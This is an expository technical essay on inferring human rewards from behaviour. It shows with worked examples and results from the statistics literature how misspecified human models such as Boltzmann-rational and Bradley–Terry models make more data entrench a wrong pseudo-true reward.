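# Reward Inference under Misspecified Human Models: How More Data Can Entrench the Wrong Values

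## Inferring what a person values from what they do

Reward inference is the attempt to work out what a person values from evidence such as their choices, their ratings or the way they carry out a task. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives an example of how this can go wrong. A robot watches a person shop for peanuts in a store that sells an expensive packet with flashy packaging and a cheaper, duller one with more peanuts in it. The shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. If the robot assumes that the shopper saw both, it will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. The robot would reach this conclusion even though it recorded the purchase correctly, because it was wrong about which packets the shopper had noticed.

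Economists have made inferences of this kind for decades. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, mentions labour economists who watch workers choose between job offers, and health economists who want to know how physicians weigh risk against benefit. Engineers took up the problem because a reinforcement-learning system, which learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, needs someone to specify that reward. This is hard to do for tasks such as scrambling an egg or driving in traffic. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed inferring the reward from people who already do the task well. Inferring a reward function from an agent's behaviour in a sequence of decisions is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The largest published use known to Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is in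 Google Maps, where a model with 360 million parameters learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, and the quality of recommended routes rose by 16 to 24%.

### The pieces of the inference

A reward function, $R$, assigns each outcome or action a number for how much the person values it. In a sequence of decisions, the person takes an action $a$ in state $s$ and moves to a new state $s'$, and $R(s,a,s')$ is the reward for that step. A policy, $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each state, so it fully describes the person's behaviour but not the reasons for it.

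People also care when things happen. The discount rate $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count: a reward $t$ steps away counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as one now. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its weight. The value of a whole course of action is then the discounted sum

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

To get from behaviour back to $R$, a learner needs an observation model, which is the assumed link from a reward function to what is observed. Where the observations are behaviour, the usual name is a human model. The observation model supplies the likelihood, $P(D \mid R)$: how probable the data $D$ would be if $R$ were the person's reward function. The learner multiplies this by a prior, its probabilities before seeing anything, and obtains the posterior, its probabilities over reward functions after seeing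 the data:

$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(D \mid R)\,P(R).$$

Everything the learner assumes about people sits in the likelihood.

### The standard human models

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) compares the three human models that most IRL methods use. All three start from $Q^*(s,a)$ or a close variant of it. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterward.

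The oldest model is optimality:

$$\pi(a \mid s) > 0 \ \text{ only if } \ a \in \arg\max_{a'} Q^*(s,a').$$

In this model, the person always takes the best available action. A single mistake contradicts the model, so it works poorly for real people.

The Boltzmann-rational model allows for slips:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a'))}.$$

The person chooses better actions more often, and large mistakes are rarer than small ones. The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably they choose well. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows their choices approach optimality.

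Under maximum causal entropy, the person's policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \alpha H(\pi(s_t))\big)\right],$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how random the choice is, and $\alpha$ is its weight. The person pursues reward while keeping their behaviour as random as they can afford. The resulting choice rule has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann one, with $1/\alpha$ in place of $\beta$. It differs in the value it uses for each action, which takes the person's future randomness into account. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defend the model with a train journey. One route is direct; the other is slightly faster provided the traveller makes every connection. Somebody who knows that they sometimes miss trains may sensibly take the direct one, even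 though a perfect traveller would not.

Economists derive the same choice rule from different assumptions. They assume that a person always picks the best option, but that each option's value includes a passing whim the observer cannot see. Kang proves that, once the scales match, both sets of assumptions imply the same distribution over everything an observer could record.

Much current data on human preferences comes from comparisons between two items, and there the usual observation model is Bradley–Terry:

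$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r(A) - r(B)))}.$$

In the Boltzmann-rational model for two options, with $\beta$ folded into the rewards, the chance of preferring one option depends only on the difference in their rewards. Equal rewards give each option a 50% chance, while a difference of 1 gives the higher-reward option 73% and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes how developers of language models ask people which of two answers is better, fit a reward model to the votes with this formula, and then train the language model towards answers that score well.

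In the peanut example, suppose the observer starts out thinking two reward functions are equally likely. A shopper who likes packaging assigns 2 to the flashy packet and 0 to the plain one, while a shopper who likes peanuts assigns 0 to the flashy packet and 2 to the plain one. With $\beta = 1$, the first shopper buys the flashy packet with probability 0.88 and the second with probability 0.12, so seeing one such purchase raises the probability that the shopper likes packaging from 50% to 88%. After three such purchases, the odds are about 400 to 1 in favor of packaging.

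Now suppose the observer realises that the flashy packet was the only one the shopper considered. The choice set (the options the person could have chosen) then has only one member, so the shopper buys it with probability 1 whatever their preferences, and the observer's posterior stays at 50% after any number of purchases. In economics, *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention* (2022) notes that a choice reveals a preference over the rejected options only if the person paid attention to them, and that a person who disregards everything except what they choose reveals no preference.

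### Three ways for the inference to fail

The simplest failure is too little data. Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee on three mornings out of four. The Bradley–Terry reward difference that best fits these choices is about 1.1 in favour of tea, but a person with no preference would choose tea on at least three of four mornings 31% of the time. If the same person chooses tea on 300 mornings out of 400, chance is no longer a plausible explanation. As data accumulates, random variation averages out, and the estimate approaches the true value if the observation model is right.

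Identifiability is a separate problem. Even if the observation model were right, unlimited data would often not single out one reward function. Suppose a driver turns left at a bridge every evening because that is the way home. A reward function that values being at home explains the drive, but so does one that values the left turn itself. Rawat and Rust show that setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it always fits the behaviour perfectly, whatever the person wants. The ambiguity matters when the bridge closes, because the driver's two possible reward functions then imply different routes.

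Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Adding 5 to every reward changes no Bradley–Terry probability, since the formula uses only differences between rewards. Choices don't determine the scale of the rewards either. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that in the entropy-based model, choices depend on the reward only through its product with the rationality parameter $\beta$. A person twice as reliable as the learner assumes is therefore indistinguishable from one whose rewards are twice as large. A learner that gets $\beta$ wrong in this way still ranks the options correctly.

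More data of the same kind cannot settle such questions. Two indistinguishable reward functions give every possible observation the same probability, so their posterior odds remain equal to their prior odds however much data is collected. A different kind of data can sometimes settle them. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that observing the same agent in two environments determines its reward function up to a constant, provided that actions have sufficiently different consequences in the two environments. In the driver's case, this would mean also observing the driver with the bridge closed.

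The shopper's case belongs under misspecification. An observation model is misspecified when no reward function it allows both reproduces the data and expresses what the person really values. Skalse and Abate put the matter in one equation. Let $g$ be the process that really turns a reward function into behaviour, and $f$ the process that the learner assumes. With unlimited data the learner arrives at a reward function $R_H$ that satisfies

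$$f(R_H) = g(R^*),$$

where $R^*$ is the true one. If $f$ and $g$ are the same, $R_H$ is right up to whatever ambiguity $f$ leaves. If they differ, $R_H$ may have to make up the difference. The real process in the supermarket includes a step at which the plain packet goes unnoticed. The observer's model has no such step, and an invented taste for packaging fills the gap.

A person's false beliefs can mislead an observer about their values, just as options they missed can. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on IRL with wrong models, describe someone who travels to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes that people know the opening hours will infer that this person wanted a walk. Raters who compare answers from language models are in a similar position whenever a flaw is hard to spot. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard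 because the two answers are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden, as when a fluent answer is subtly misleading. Both kinds can produce votes near 50–50, and a Bradley–Terry fit then assigns the two answers nearly equal rewards in either case.

A larger sample would not remove these errors the way it averages out noise. Steinhardt, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, explains why with the example of a straight line fitted to points from a curve. The slope depends on which stretch of the curve the points came from. A thousand times as many points from the same stretch would determine that slope more precisely but leave the line just as wrong elsewhere. Points from a wider stretch would reveal the bend. The error is harder to detect in the shopper's case, because the false reward function predicts the purchases very well and nothing in the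 record looks amiss. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), the reward that the model implies "remains well defined but need not equal the agent's structural reward".

Extra observations improve the learner's estimate of what the person does, but the error is in how the learner infers values from behavior. Seeing more purchases in the same shop does not test that inference. The learner usually approaches the pseudo-true reward rather than the person's actual reward. This is the reward function whose predictions under the assumed model come closest to the real data.

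### Predicting people and knowing what they value

None of this matters if the machine only has to imitate the shopper. Buying the flashy packet is then the right answer, because the shopper would have done the same in the same shop, even if the machine's theory of why is wrong. Skalse and Abate also treat imitation as a separate case, in which the inferred reward is a tool and it matters little whether it matches the person's real intentions, as long as the copying goes well. But a machine that shops on the person's behalf sees both packets, and with the wrong reward function it will pay more for fewer peanuts when the person would have been glad of the other packet.

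High predictive accuracy is weak protection against inferring the wrong values. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that assumes this person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A system that understands the goal could be right every time, but small errors in its account of how the work leads to the goal could easily push it below 99%. Selecting for accuracy would then favour the system that is wrong about the person's values. Steinhardt and Evans think it reasonable to expect that a closer look would help, since people who study for an exam go about it differently from people who study for fun. But they would not count on it, because simple models that ignore the underlying mechanism have sometimes predicted better than models that include it.

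Economists infer people's preferences to predict how they would respond to untried policies. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily and has seldom varied the tax, so past behaviour alone reveals little about what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues (2022) inferred car buyers' preferences under the existing tax and used them to simulate other taxes. The simulations showed that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise total revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Imitating past behaviour could not have produced this forecast, because nobody had yet bought cars under the new taxes. However, the forecast is reliable only to the extent that the assumed link between what buyers want and what they buy is accurate.

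### Four responses

Hardly anyone in this literature thinks the standard human models are true. Skalse and Abate doubt that any realistic model could be entirely free of misspecification, except perhaps in very narrow domains. Researchers disagree about what a learner should do about this misspecification.

Some researchers want better models of people, which include their false beliefs, impatience and limited attention, and expect the inferred reward to improve as the model does. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that several earlier attempts still assume a policy that stays fixed over time, although people learn. Other researchers distrust the inference itself, because no human model will ever be exact and a small error in the model can produce a large error in the reward function. A proposal from statistics keeps the doubtful model but updates on it more slowly,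 raising the likelihood to a power below 1 so that each observation counts for less. The last proposal uses evidence other than behaviour. It relies on value decoders, which are statistical models that estimate how much a person values something from recorded brain activity.

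## How additional data makes a wrong conclusion certain

All four responses start from the same arithmetic. Suppose a learner is comparing two reward functions, $R_1$ and $R_2$, after observing $n$ choices $x_1,\dots,x_n$. If the choices are independent given the reward function, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{P(R_1\mid D)}{P(R_2\mid D)}=\log\frac{P(R_1)}{P(R_2)}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(x_i\mid R_1)}{p(x_i\mid R_2)}.$$

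The left-hand side is the log of the posterior odds. It is 0 when the two reward functions are equally probable, and every increase of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The prior contributes one term, and each choice adds another, which is positive if the choice was more probable under $R_1$ than under $R_2$.

By the law of large numbers, the average of these terms approaches its expected value under the person's actual choice frequencies, so the sum is roughly $n$ times that value. As $n$ grows, the learner becomes certain of $R_1$ if the expected value is positive and of $R_2$ if it is negative. The person's real values affect the outcome only through their choices.

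### A person who picks the better option 45% of the time

Suppose someone buys lunch at the same counter every day and values lunch A over lunch B by 1. A Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta=1$ would pick A 73% of the time, but this person is always in a hurry and B is at the top of the menu, so they pick A only 45% of the time. The learner has no information about the menu. It uses a Boltzmann choice model with $\beta=1$ and assigns equal probability to A being better by 1 and B being better by 1.

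Under the first possibility, A has probability 0.73 and B has 0.27, and under the second these probabilities are swapped. Their ratio is exactly $e$, so each choice of B adds 1 to the log odds in favour of the wrong reward and each choice of A subtracts 1. B is chosen 55% of the time, so these log odds increase by an average of $0.55-0.45=0.10$ per choice. The expected log odds are 10 after 100 choices, or about 22,000 to 1, and 100 after 1,000 choices, or more than $10^{43}$ to 1.

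Individual runs vary a good deal at first. The standard deviation of the log odds is about $\sqrt{n}$, so after 100 choices it is 10, as large as the expected value, and a moderately lucky run leaves the learner undecided. But the expected value grows in proportion to $n$, faster than the standard deviation, so the chance that the choices favour the wrong reward rises from 55% after one choice to about 82% after 100 and 99.9% after 1,000. A learner that stopped after one choice would be wrong slightly more often than not, but only 73% confident. After 1,000 choices it is almost always wrong and nearly certain of its conclusion.

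A good prior does not help for long. If the learner starts out favouring the true reward by 1,000 to 1, it has a head start of 6.9 in log odds, which the drift cancels after about 69 choices. Starting at a million to 1 only doubles that number. A recent review, *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026), makes the broader point that the influence of a bad prior fades as the sample grows, whereas collecting more data generally does not help when the model is bad.

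### The pseudo-true reward

To find out which reward function wins in general, let $q(x)$ be the probability with which the person really makes choice $x$, and $p_R(x)$ the probability the observation model assigns to it under reward function $R$. The KL divergence between them is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_R)=\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p_R(x)}.$$

It is zero if the predictions match the real frequencies exactly and positive otherwise. The average term in the sum over choices turns out to be a difference of two such divergences, because the $\log q(x)$ parts cancel:

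$$\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log\frac{p_{R_1}(x)}{p_{R_2}(x)}\right]=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_{R_2})-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_{R_1}).$$

So inference settles on the reward function with the smaller divergence. For the lunch buyer, the true reward has a divergence of 0.175 and the false one 0.075. Neither predicts the 45% share well, but the false reward's prediction of 27% is closer than the true reward's 73%. The difference between the two divergences, 0.10, is the drift from before.

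The same comparison applies to any pair of candidates, so with many reward functions in play the overall winner is

$$R^{\dagger}=\arg\min_R\ \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_R).$$

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior concentrates on a limiting set of candidates, which contains only the true one if the model is correct. If the model is wrong, the set consists of the candidates with the smallest divergence from the distribution that generated the data. A reward in this set is called a pseudo-true reward. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, give a modern version with a rate. They show that the posterior probability of any closed set of candidates that excludes the best-predicting ones shrinks exponentially with the number of observations, and that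 it shrinks faster the worse the set's best member predicts. They assume that the full set of candidates is closed and bounded, that probabilities vary continuously across candidates, and that the prior density is positive everywhere. They also cite later work that extends the result to dependent observations.

White showed in 1982 that maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter that makes the data most probable, approaches the same limit as Bayesian learning. The same applies to reward models in language-model training, to the extent that developers fit them by maximum likelihood.

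The Bayesian updating here works as it should. Jewson reviews a result by Bissiri and colleagues (2016) that derives the posterior without assuming a true model. In that derivation, the posterior is the distribution over parameters that best balances predicting the observed data, scored by log probability, against staying close to the prior. On this reading, the learner has found the reward function under which its model best predicts lunch orders.

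### When two wrong answers tie

Suppose the menu's pull were slightly weaker and the person picked A exactly half the time. The two reward functions would then predict the choices equally badly, and the log odds between them would have no average drift. The learner would still become confident, because the log odds would follow a random walk, which tends to move far from zero as choices accumulate. After 10,000 choices, their standard deviation would be 100, and there would be a 96% chance that the learner was more than 99% certain of one reward function or the other, with luck determining which. Given enough further choices, the learner would switch to the opposite conclusion and back again, indefinitely.

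Berk had already noticed that the posterior need not settle. In Esponda and Pouzo's coin version of the example, the coin is fair, but the model allows only a 25% or a 75% chance of heads. In *Some Bayesian Finger-Puzzle Exercises*, Shalizi (2009) gives an example in which the data are an even mixture of two bell curves centred at −1 and +1. The learner assumes there is only one curve and gives even odds to each centre. Before seeing any data, it averages over the two possibilities, so its prediction is exactly right. As observations come in, it becomes confident in one curve and later in the other, and its predictions get worse.

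A similar problem occurs with evolutionary trees. According to *Statistical and computational challenges in molecular phylogenetics and evolution*, the introduction to a Royal Society journal issue, a Bayesian analysis of large data sets can assign increasingly high probability to an incorrect tree. This happens when the candidate trees are nearly equally correct, or nearly equally incorrect, and confidence rises faster than accuracy. One paper in the issue got better results by changing the prior on branch lengths. This problem is less severe than the lunch counter's, where no prior that leaves both rewards possible would stop the steady drift.

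### Letting the reward difference take any value

A learner that considers only two reward functions may look like too easy a target. So let the difference $d$ between the rewards of A and B be any number, with the same Bradley–Terry formula linking it to choices. The best-predicting difference is now the one that reproduces the 45% share:

$$d^{\dagger}=\log\frac{0.45}{0.55}\approx-0.20.$$

The posterior narrows around this value with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n\times0.45\times0.55}$, or roughly $2/\sqrt{n}$. After 100 choices that is 0.2, so zero, the point of indifference, is one standard deviation away. With a flat prior and a typical sample, the learner is about 84% sure that the person prefers B. This is much less confident than the earlier 22,000 to 1 because the learner can now consider the values in between. But after 10,000 choices the standard deviation is 0.02, which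 puts zero ten standard deviations away and the true difference of 1 sixty away.

The example also shows that people use the word "misspecified" differently. Jewson calls a model misspecified when no parameter value reproduces the distribution of the data. By that definition, this learner's model is not misspecified, because −0.20 reproduces the data exactly. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson, 2024) calls a model misspecified when the assumed relation fails at the true value of the quantity of interest, even if some other value fits perfectly. This is the sense that applied to the peanut shopper.

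Shalizi says that a sensible statistician would compare the fitted model's predictions with the data and notice that something was wrong. This check works for his examples, and it would also work for the learner with only two reward functions, which expects A 27% of the time but sees it 45% of the time. If $d$ can take any value, however, the comparison shows no mismatch.

The learner is still right about the 45% share, which is the average of the data. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, point out that for a large family of models, including this one, the fitted model gets that average right even when the model is wrong. As with the peanut shopper, only the step from choices to values is wrong.

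### How wide the posterior is

Berk's result concerns where the posterior ends up, and *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) describes its shape. In smooth models with a single best parameter $\theta^{\dagger}$, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred at the maximum-likelihood estimate, which converges to $\theta^{\dagger}$. The posterior's width shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as it would if the model were right, so four times as much data halves it. The learner therefore cannot tell from the rate of narrowing that its model is wrong.

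*Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) proves a version of the theorem without the technical smoothness conditions, provided that the log-likelihood is concave in the parameters and the prior is log-concave. The Bradley–Terry log-likelihood is concave in the rewards, so the result is relevant to learners that give each option its own reward or score options by a weighted sum of their features. The result generally does not cover neural networks, because their log-likelihood is generally not concave in the weights.

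Kleijn and van der Vaart's main point is about what the width means. A 95% credible interval is one that holds 95% of the posterior probability. With a correct model and plenty of data, it is also an interval that would catch the right value in about 95% of repeated samples. With a wrong model the two come apart, even if one counts $\theta^{\dagger}$ as the right value. The variance of the posterior is approximately

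$$\frac{1}{n}V^{-1},$$

where $V$ measures how sharply the KL divergence curves upward around $\theta^{\dagger}$. The variance of the estimate from one sample to the next is approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}V^{-1}\Lambda V^{-1},$$

where $\Lambda$ measures how much the slope of the log-likelihood at $\theta^{\dagger}$ varies between observations. Statisticians call this second expression the sandwich covariance, since $\Lambda$ sits between two copies of $V^{-1}$. If the model is correct, $\Lambda=V$ and the two formulas agree.

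Kleijn and van der Vaart illustrate the mismatch with a learner who estimates an average and assumes that the data have variance 1, when the true variance is $\sigma^2$. The posterior's width depends on the assumed variance, but the sampling error depends on the true variance. If $\sigma=3$, the learner's 95% interval contains the true average only about 49% of the time. If $\sigma=0.5$, the interval almost always contains it but is wider than necessary. Coverage approaches 0% as $\sigma$ grows and 100% as $\sigma$ shrinks.

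In the lunch buyer's case, however, the posterior is centred on the wrong value but has the correct width. With independent choices, both $V$ and $\Lambda$ equal $0.45\times0.55=0.2475$, so the posterior's standard deviation of 0.02 after 10,000 choices correctly measures the sampling error.

The width would also be wrong if the choices were not independent. Suppose the person decides once every ten days and otherwise repeats the last order out of habit. Then 10,000 purchases contain only 1,000 decisions, and the real sampling error is about 0.06, but the learner reports 0.02. A sandwich formula adapted to repeated orders would correct the reported error but leave the estimate at −0.20, still about three standard deviations from zero.

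The statistician David Freedman objected to the whole practice of using robust standard errors in *On the So-Called "Huber Sandwich Estimator" and "Robust Standard Errors"* (2009). If a model is nearly right, the usual standard errors are nearly right too, and the correction hardly matters. If the model is seriously wrong, the correction may fix the variance, but it ignores the bias, and the quantity being estimated is probably meaningless. King and Roberts (2015) argue in *How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems They Do Not Fix* that a large gap between the ordinary and corrected standard errors is evidence that the model is wrong, and that it takes considerable optimism to assume the error has harmed only the standard errors. Both points apply to reward inference, where the reason for estimating a reward is to act on its value. Tempering the posterior does not change its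 limit either, because the learning rate affects only how fast the posterior concentrates, as Zafar and Nicholls (2024) note in *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks*.

Andrews and colleagues study whether a learner that admits its model may be wrong could still reasonably act on the pseudo-true value. They consider a decision-maker who knows the distribution of the data perfectly, so there is no sampling error. Within the class of priors they consider, beliefs concentrate on the pseudo-true value only if the decision-maker assumes the model's error is as small as the data permit, and keeps assuming this after the data have shown the model to be badly wrong. Small changes to the prior undo the concentration. Andrews and colleagues propose intervals around the pseudo-true value that widen with the misfit between model and data.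 This is a sensible remedy when there is misfit to measure, but there is none in the lunch orders, which −0.20 fits exactly.

### When the wrong limit does no harm

The pseudo-true reward can differ from the real one without leading to a bad decision. Suppose the menu's pull is weak enough that the person still picks A 60% of the time. The limit is then $\log(0.60/0.40)\approx0.41$, which understates the preference but has the right sign. The learner that considers only two reward functions drifts towards the true one by 0.20 per choice. If the machine only has to hand over A or B, it will hand over A, and more data makes it more reliably correct.

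In this example, more data makes the learner more certain of the right preference if the person chooses the option they prefer more than 50% of the time, and of the wrong one if they choose it less often than that. The menu therefore misleads the learner only if its bias is strong enough to reverse the person's majority choice. This takes a large bias when the preference is strong, and a much smaller one when the options are close in value.

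Even when the learner correctly infers that the person prefers A to B, its estimate of how much they prefer it matters if there is a trade-off. Suppose getting A requires a wait that reduces the person's reward by 0.6 on the same scale. The person would choose to wait, since A is worth 1 more to them than B, but the learner estimates that difference at only 0.41, so it brings B.

Occasional slips distort the inferred sizes of reward differences more drastically, because KL divergence is very sensitive to events to which a model assigns almost no probability. Jewson notes that the penalty for an observation, minus the log of its predicted probability, grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Suppose a person presses the wrong button 5% of the time, whatever is at stake. The Boltzmann model with $\beta=1$ does not include such slips and assigns almost no probability to errors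 when the stakes are high, so it can fit them only by shrinking the inferred reward difference. A true difference of 5 is inferred as about 2.8, and a true difference of 10 as about 2.9.

The machine still ranks the outcomes correctly, but to weigh risks it also needs to know the sizes of the losses. Suppose the two differences are losses relative to the same safe outcome. Given a choice between a certain loss of 5 and a 60% chance of a loss of 10, the person would take the certain loss, because the gamble loses 6 on average. The machine puts the two losses at 2.8 and 2.9, so it chooses the gamble, which by its estimate loses only 1.74 on average.

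### How the limit depends on what the learner observes

The real choice frequencies $q$ in the KL formula depend on both the person and the circumstances in which the learner observes them. Suppose the lunch buyer is rushed only on some days. On the other days, they read the whole menu and pick A 73% of the time, as the model assumes. A learner that pools all the days without recording which were rushed will reach the following limits.

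| Share of observed days that are rushed | Share of choices that are A | Inferred difference in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 59% | 0.37 |
| 82% | 50% | 0.00 |
| 90% | 48% | −0.09 |
| 100% | 45% | −0.20 |

The person's values are the same in every row. A camera that runs only during the lunchtime rush and one that runs all afternoon would lead to opposite conclusions about those values. Enough data from either camera would raise confidence in its conclusion to any desired level.

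In *Models as Approximations — Part II*, Buja, Richard Berk and colleagues (2016) call an estimated quantity well specified if it lacks this dependence, meaning that its target stays the same wherever the observations come from. They expect real data to usually fail this standard. Andrews and colleagues show what happens when it fails, using a model of yes-or-no outcomes much like Bradley–Terry. Like Steinhardt's straight line fitted to a curve, the model cannot match all the observed frequencies at once, and a standard way of fitting it prioritizes the most common situations in the data. The fit is then worst for rare situations, which may be the ones where a learner needs its estimate.

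The problem is more complicated when the learner's actions affect what it sees next. Esponda and Pouzo analyse a person who overrates their own ability and tries to learn the return on effort. Their output is (ability + effort) × return, plus noise. Suppose their true ability is 1 but they are sure it is 2, the true return is 1, and the best effort equals the return. The person starts with an effort of 1 and gets 2 on average, where they expected 3. Because they are sure of their ability, they blame the return, estimate it at 2/3 and cut their effort to match. The new average is about 1.67, which implies a return of 0.625, so they cut their effort again. Effort and estimated return both settle at about 0.618. At that point the average result exactly matches what the person expects, so they cannot learn from more data from the same routine that they are working too little.

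In other cases, behavior never settles. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a firm can charge 2 or 10 for its product and would sell 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one. It assumes that demand follows a straight line, but the lines it considers don't include the true one. Data from the low price alone lead it to expect 10 sales at the high price, for a revenue of 100 instead of its current 68, so it raises the price. Data from the high price alone then make the low one look better. The firm keeps switching between the two indefinitely. In the only stable pattern, it charges 10 in one period out of 36, although always charging 2 would earn the most.

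Both outcomes are possible when a machine acts on the reward it has inferred. If it infers that the lunch buyer likes B and starts ordering B ahead of time, it will mostly observe them eating B.

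## The view that better models of people give better inferred rewards

If a lunch buyer's hurry misleads the learner, an obvious remedy is to add the hurry to the model. The model would still be imperfect, so this is only worth doing if partial improvements help. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines whether they do. Reward learning looks hopeless if small errors in the human model can ruin the inferred reward, but if a better model guarantees a better reward, research on human behaviour is worthwhile even though it will never be finished. Hong and colleagues prove a result in each direction and consider the encouraging one more important.

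### How far a model is from a person

Let the numbers $\theta$ describe a reward function, for example by giving the weight a driver puts on speed. A person with reward $\theta$ follows the policy $\pi^*(a\mid s;\theta)$, and the learner assumes that they follow $\tilde\pi(a\mid s;\theta)$. The worst-case policy divergence is the largest gap between the two, over all states and all reward functions:

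$$d_{\text{worst}}=\sup_{s,\,\theta}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta)\,\big\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta)\big).$$

The weighted policy divergence averages the gap at the true reward $\theta^*$, giving each state a weight according to how often it comes up:

$$d_{\text{avg}}=\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\big\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big].$$

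A human model that is badly wrong only in situations people rarely encounter has a large worst-case divergence but a small weighted one. Hong and colleagues measure reward error as the squared distance $\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|^2$ between the inferred reward $\hat\theta$ and the true reward $\theta^*$. They define the true reward as the one that best explains the recorded data under the person's real policy, which removes sampling error and leaves only the error due to the human model.

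Their first theorem is discouraging because it shows that an adversary can construct a person whose behavior stays within any limit on worst-case divergence from the learner's model, however small, but whose inferred reward is still very far from the true one.

At the lunch counter, for example, suppose the learner considers reward differences between −20 and 20, and the person presses the wrong button about once in 22,000 tries, whatever is at stake. If they value lunch A over lunch B by 20, the Boltzmann model with $\beta=1$ predicts one choice of B in about 485 million. The learner sees one in 22,000 and infers a difference of 10. The worst-case divergence is about 0.0004, but the squared error is 100. If differences can reach 40 and slips are correspondingly rarer, the divergence falls to about 0.00000004 and the squared error rises to 400. When preferences are this strong, choice probabilities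 barely change with the reward, so a tiny change in behaviour leads to a large change in the inferred reward.

Hong and colleagues describe the biases in their construction as adversarial. But rare slips are fairly ordinary, and the earlier example with a 5% slip rate had the same effect on a smaller scale. Many preferences are weak enough that the choice probabilities vary with their strength, which protects the learner in practice.

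### The condition that makes the error proportional

The encouraging theorem turns this protection into an assumption called strong log-concavity. Imagine plotting the log probability of an observed action against the reward parameters. If the function is log-concave, the plot has no separate peaks and no dips between equally good explanations. If it is strongly log-concave, it also curves downward everywhere at a rate of at least some positive number $c$, so it has no flat stretches. Under this condition, Hong and colleagues prove that, in expectation,

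$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|^2\ \le\ \frac{2}{c}\,d_{\text{avg}}.$$

The inferred reward $\hat\theta$ maximizes the average log-likelihood. Because the log-likelihood has curvature of at least $c$, its value at the true reward $\theta^*$ is lower by at least $\frac{c}{2}\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|^2$. This gap is at most $d_{\text{avg}}$, because no reward function in the model predicts the person's choices better than the person's own policy does. Therefore $\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \le 2d_{\text{avg}}/c$.

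In the original lunch example, the learner infers a difference of −0.20 instead of 1, and the divergence at the true reward is 0.175. The curvature of the Bradley–Terry loss is at least 0.197 between −0.20 and 1, so the theorem's upper bound on the squared error is 1.78. The actual squared error is 1.44.

Suppose the learner now accounts for half of the menu's pull towards B. The divergence falls to 0.045 and the bound to 0.37. The inferred difference becomes 0.40, with a squared error of 0.36. The learner still has the size of the preference wrong, but it now brings the person the right lunch. This is the best case for the optimistic view, because the learner didn't need a perfect model of the person.

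Hong and colleagues also bound the error for two familiar biases, false beliefs about what actions lead to and short-sightedness. In both cases the bound on the reward error is proportional to the size of the person's mistake. For a Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta=1$ and rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, bounds of this kind follow from the effect of the mistake on $Q^*$. If the person's beliefs about the next state are off by at most $\delta$ in probability, then

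$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|^2\ \le\ \frac{4}{c}\cdot\frac{\gamma R_{\max}\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

If instead the person discounts at $\gamma'$ while the learner assumes $\gamma$, then

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|^2\ \le\ \frac{4}{c}\cdot\frac{R_{\max}\,|\gamma-\gamma'|}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma')}.$$

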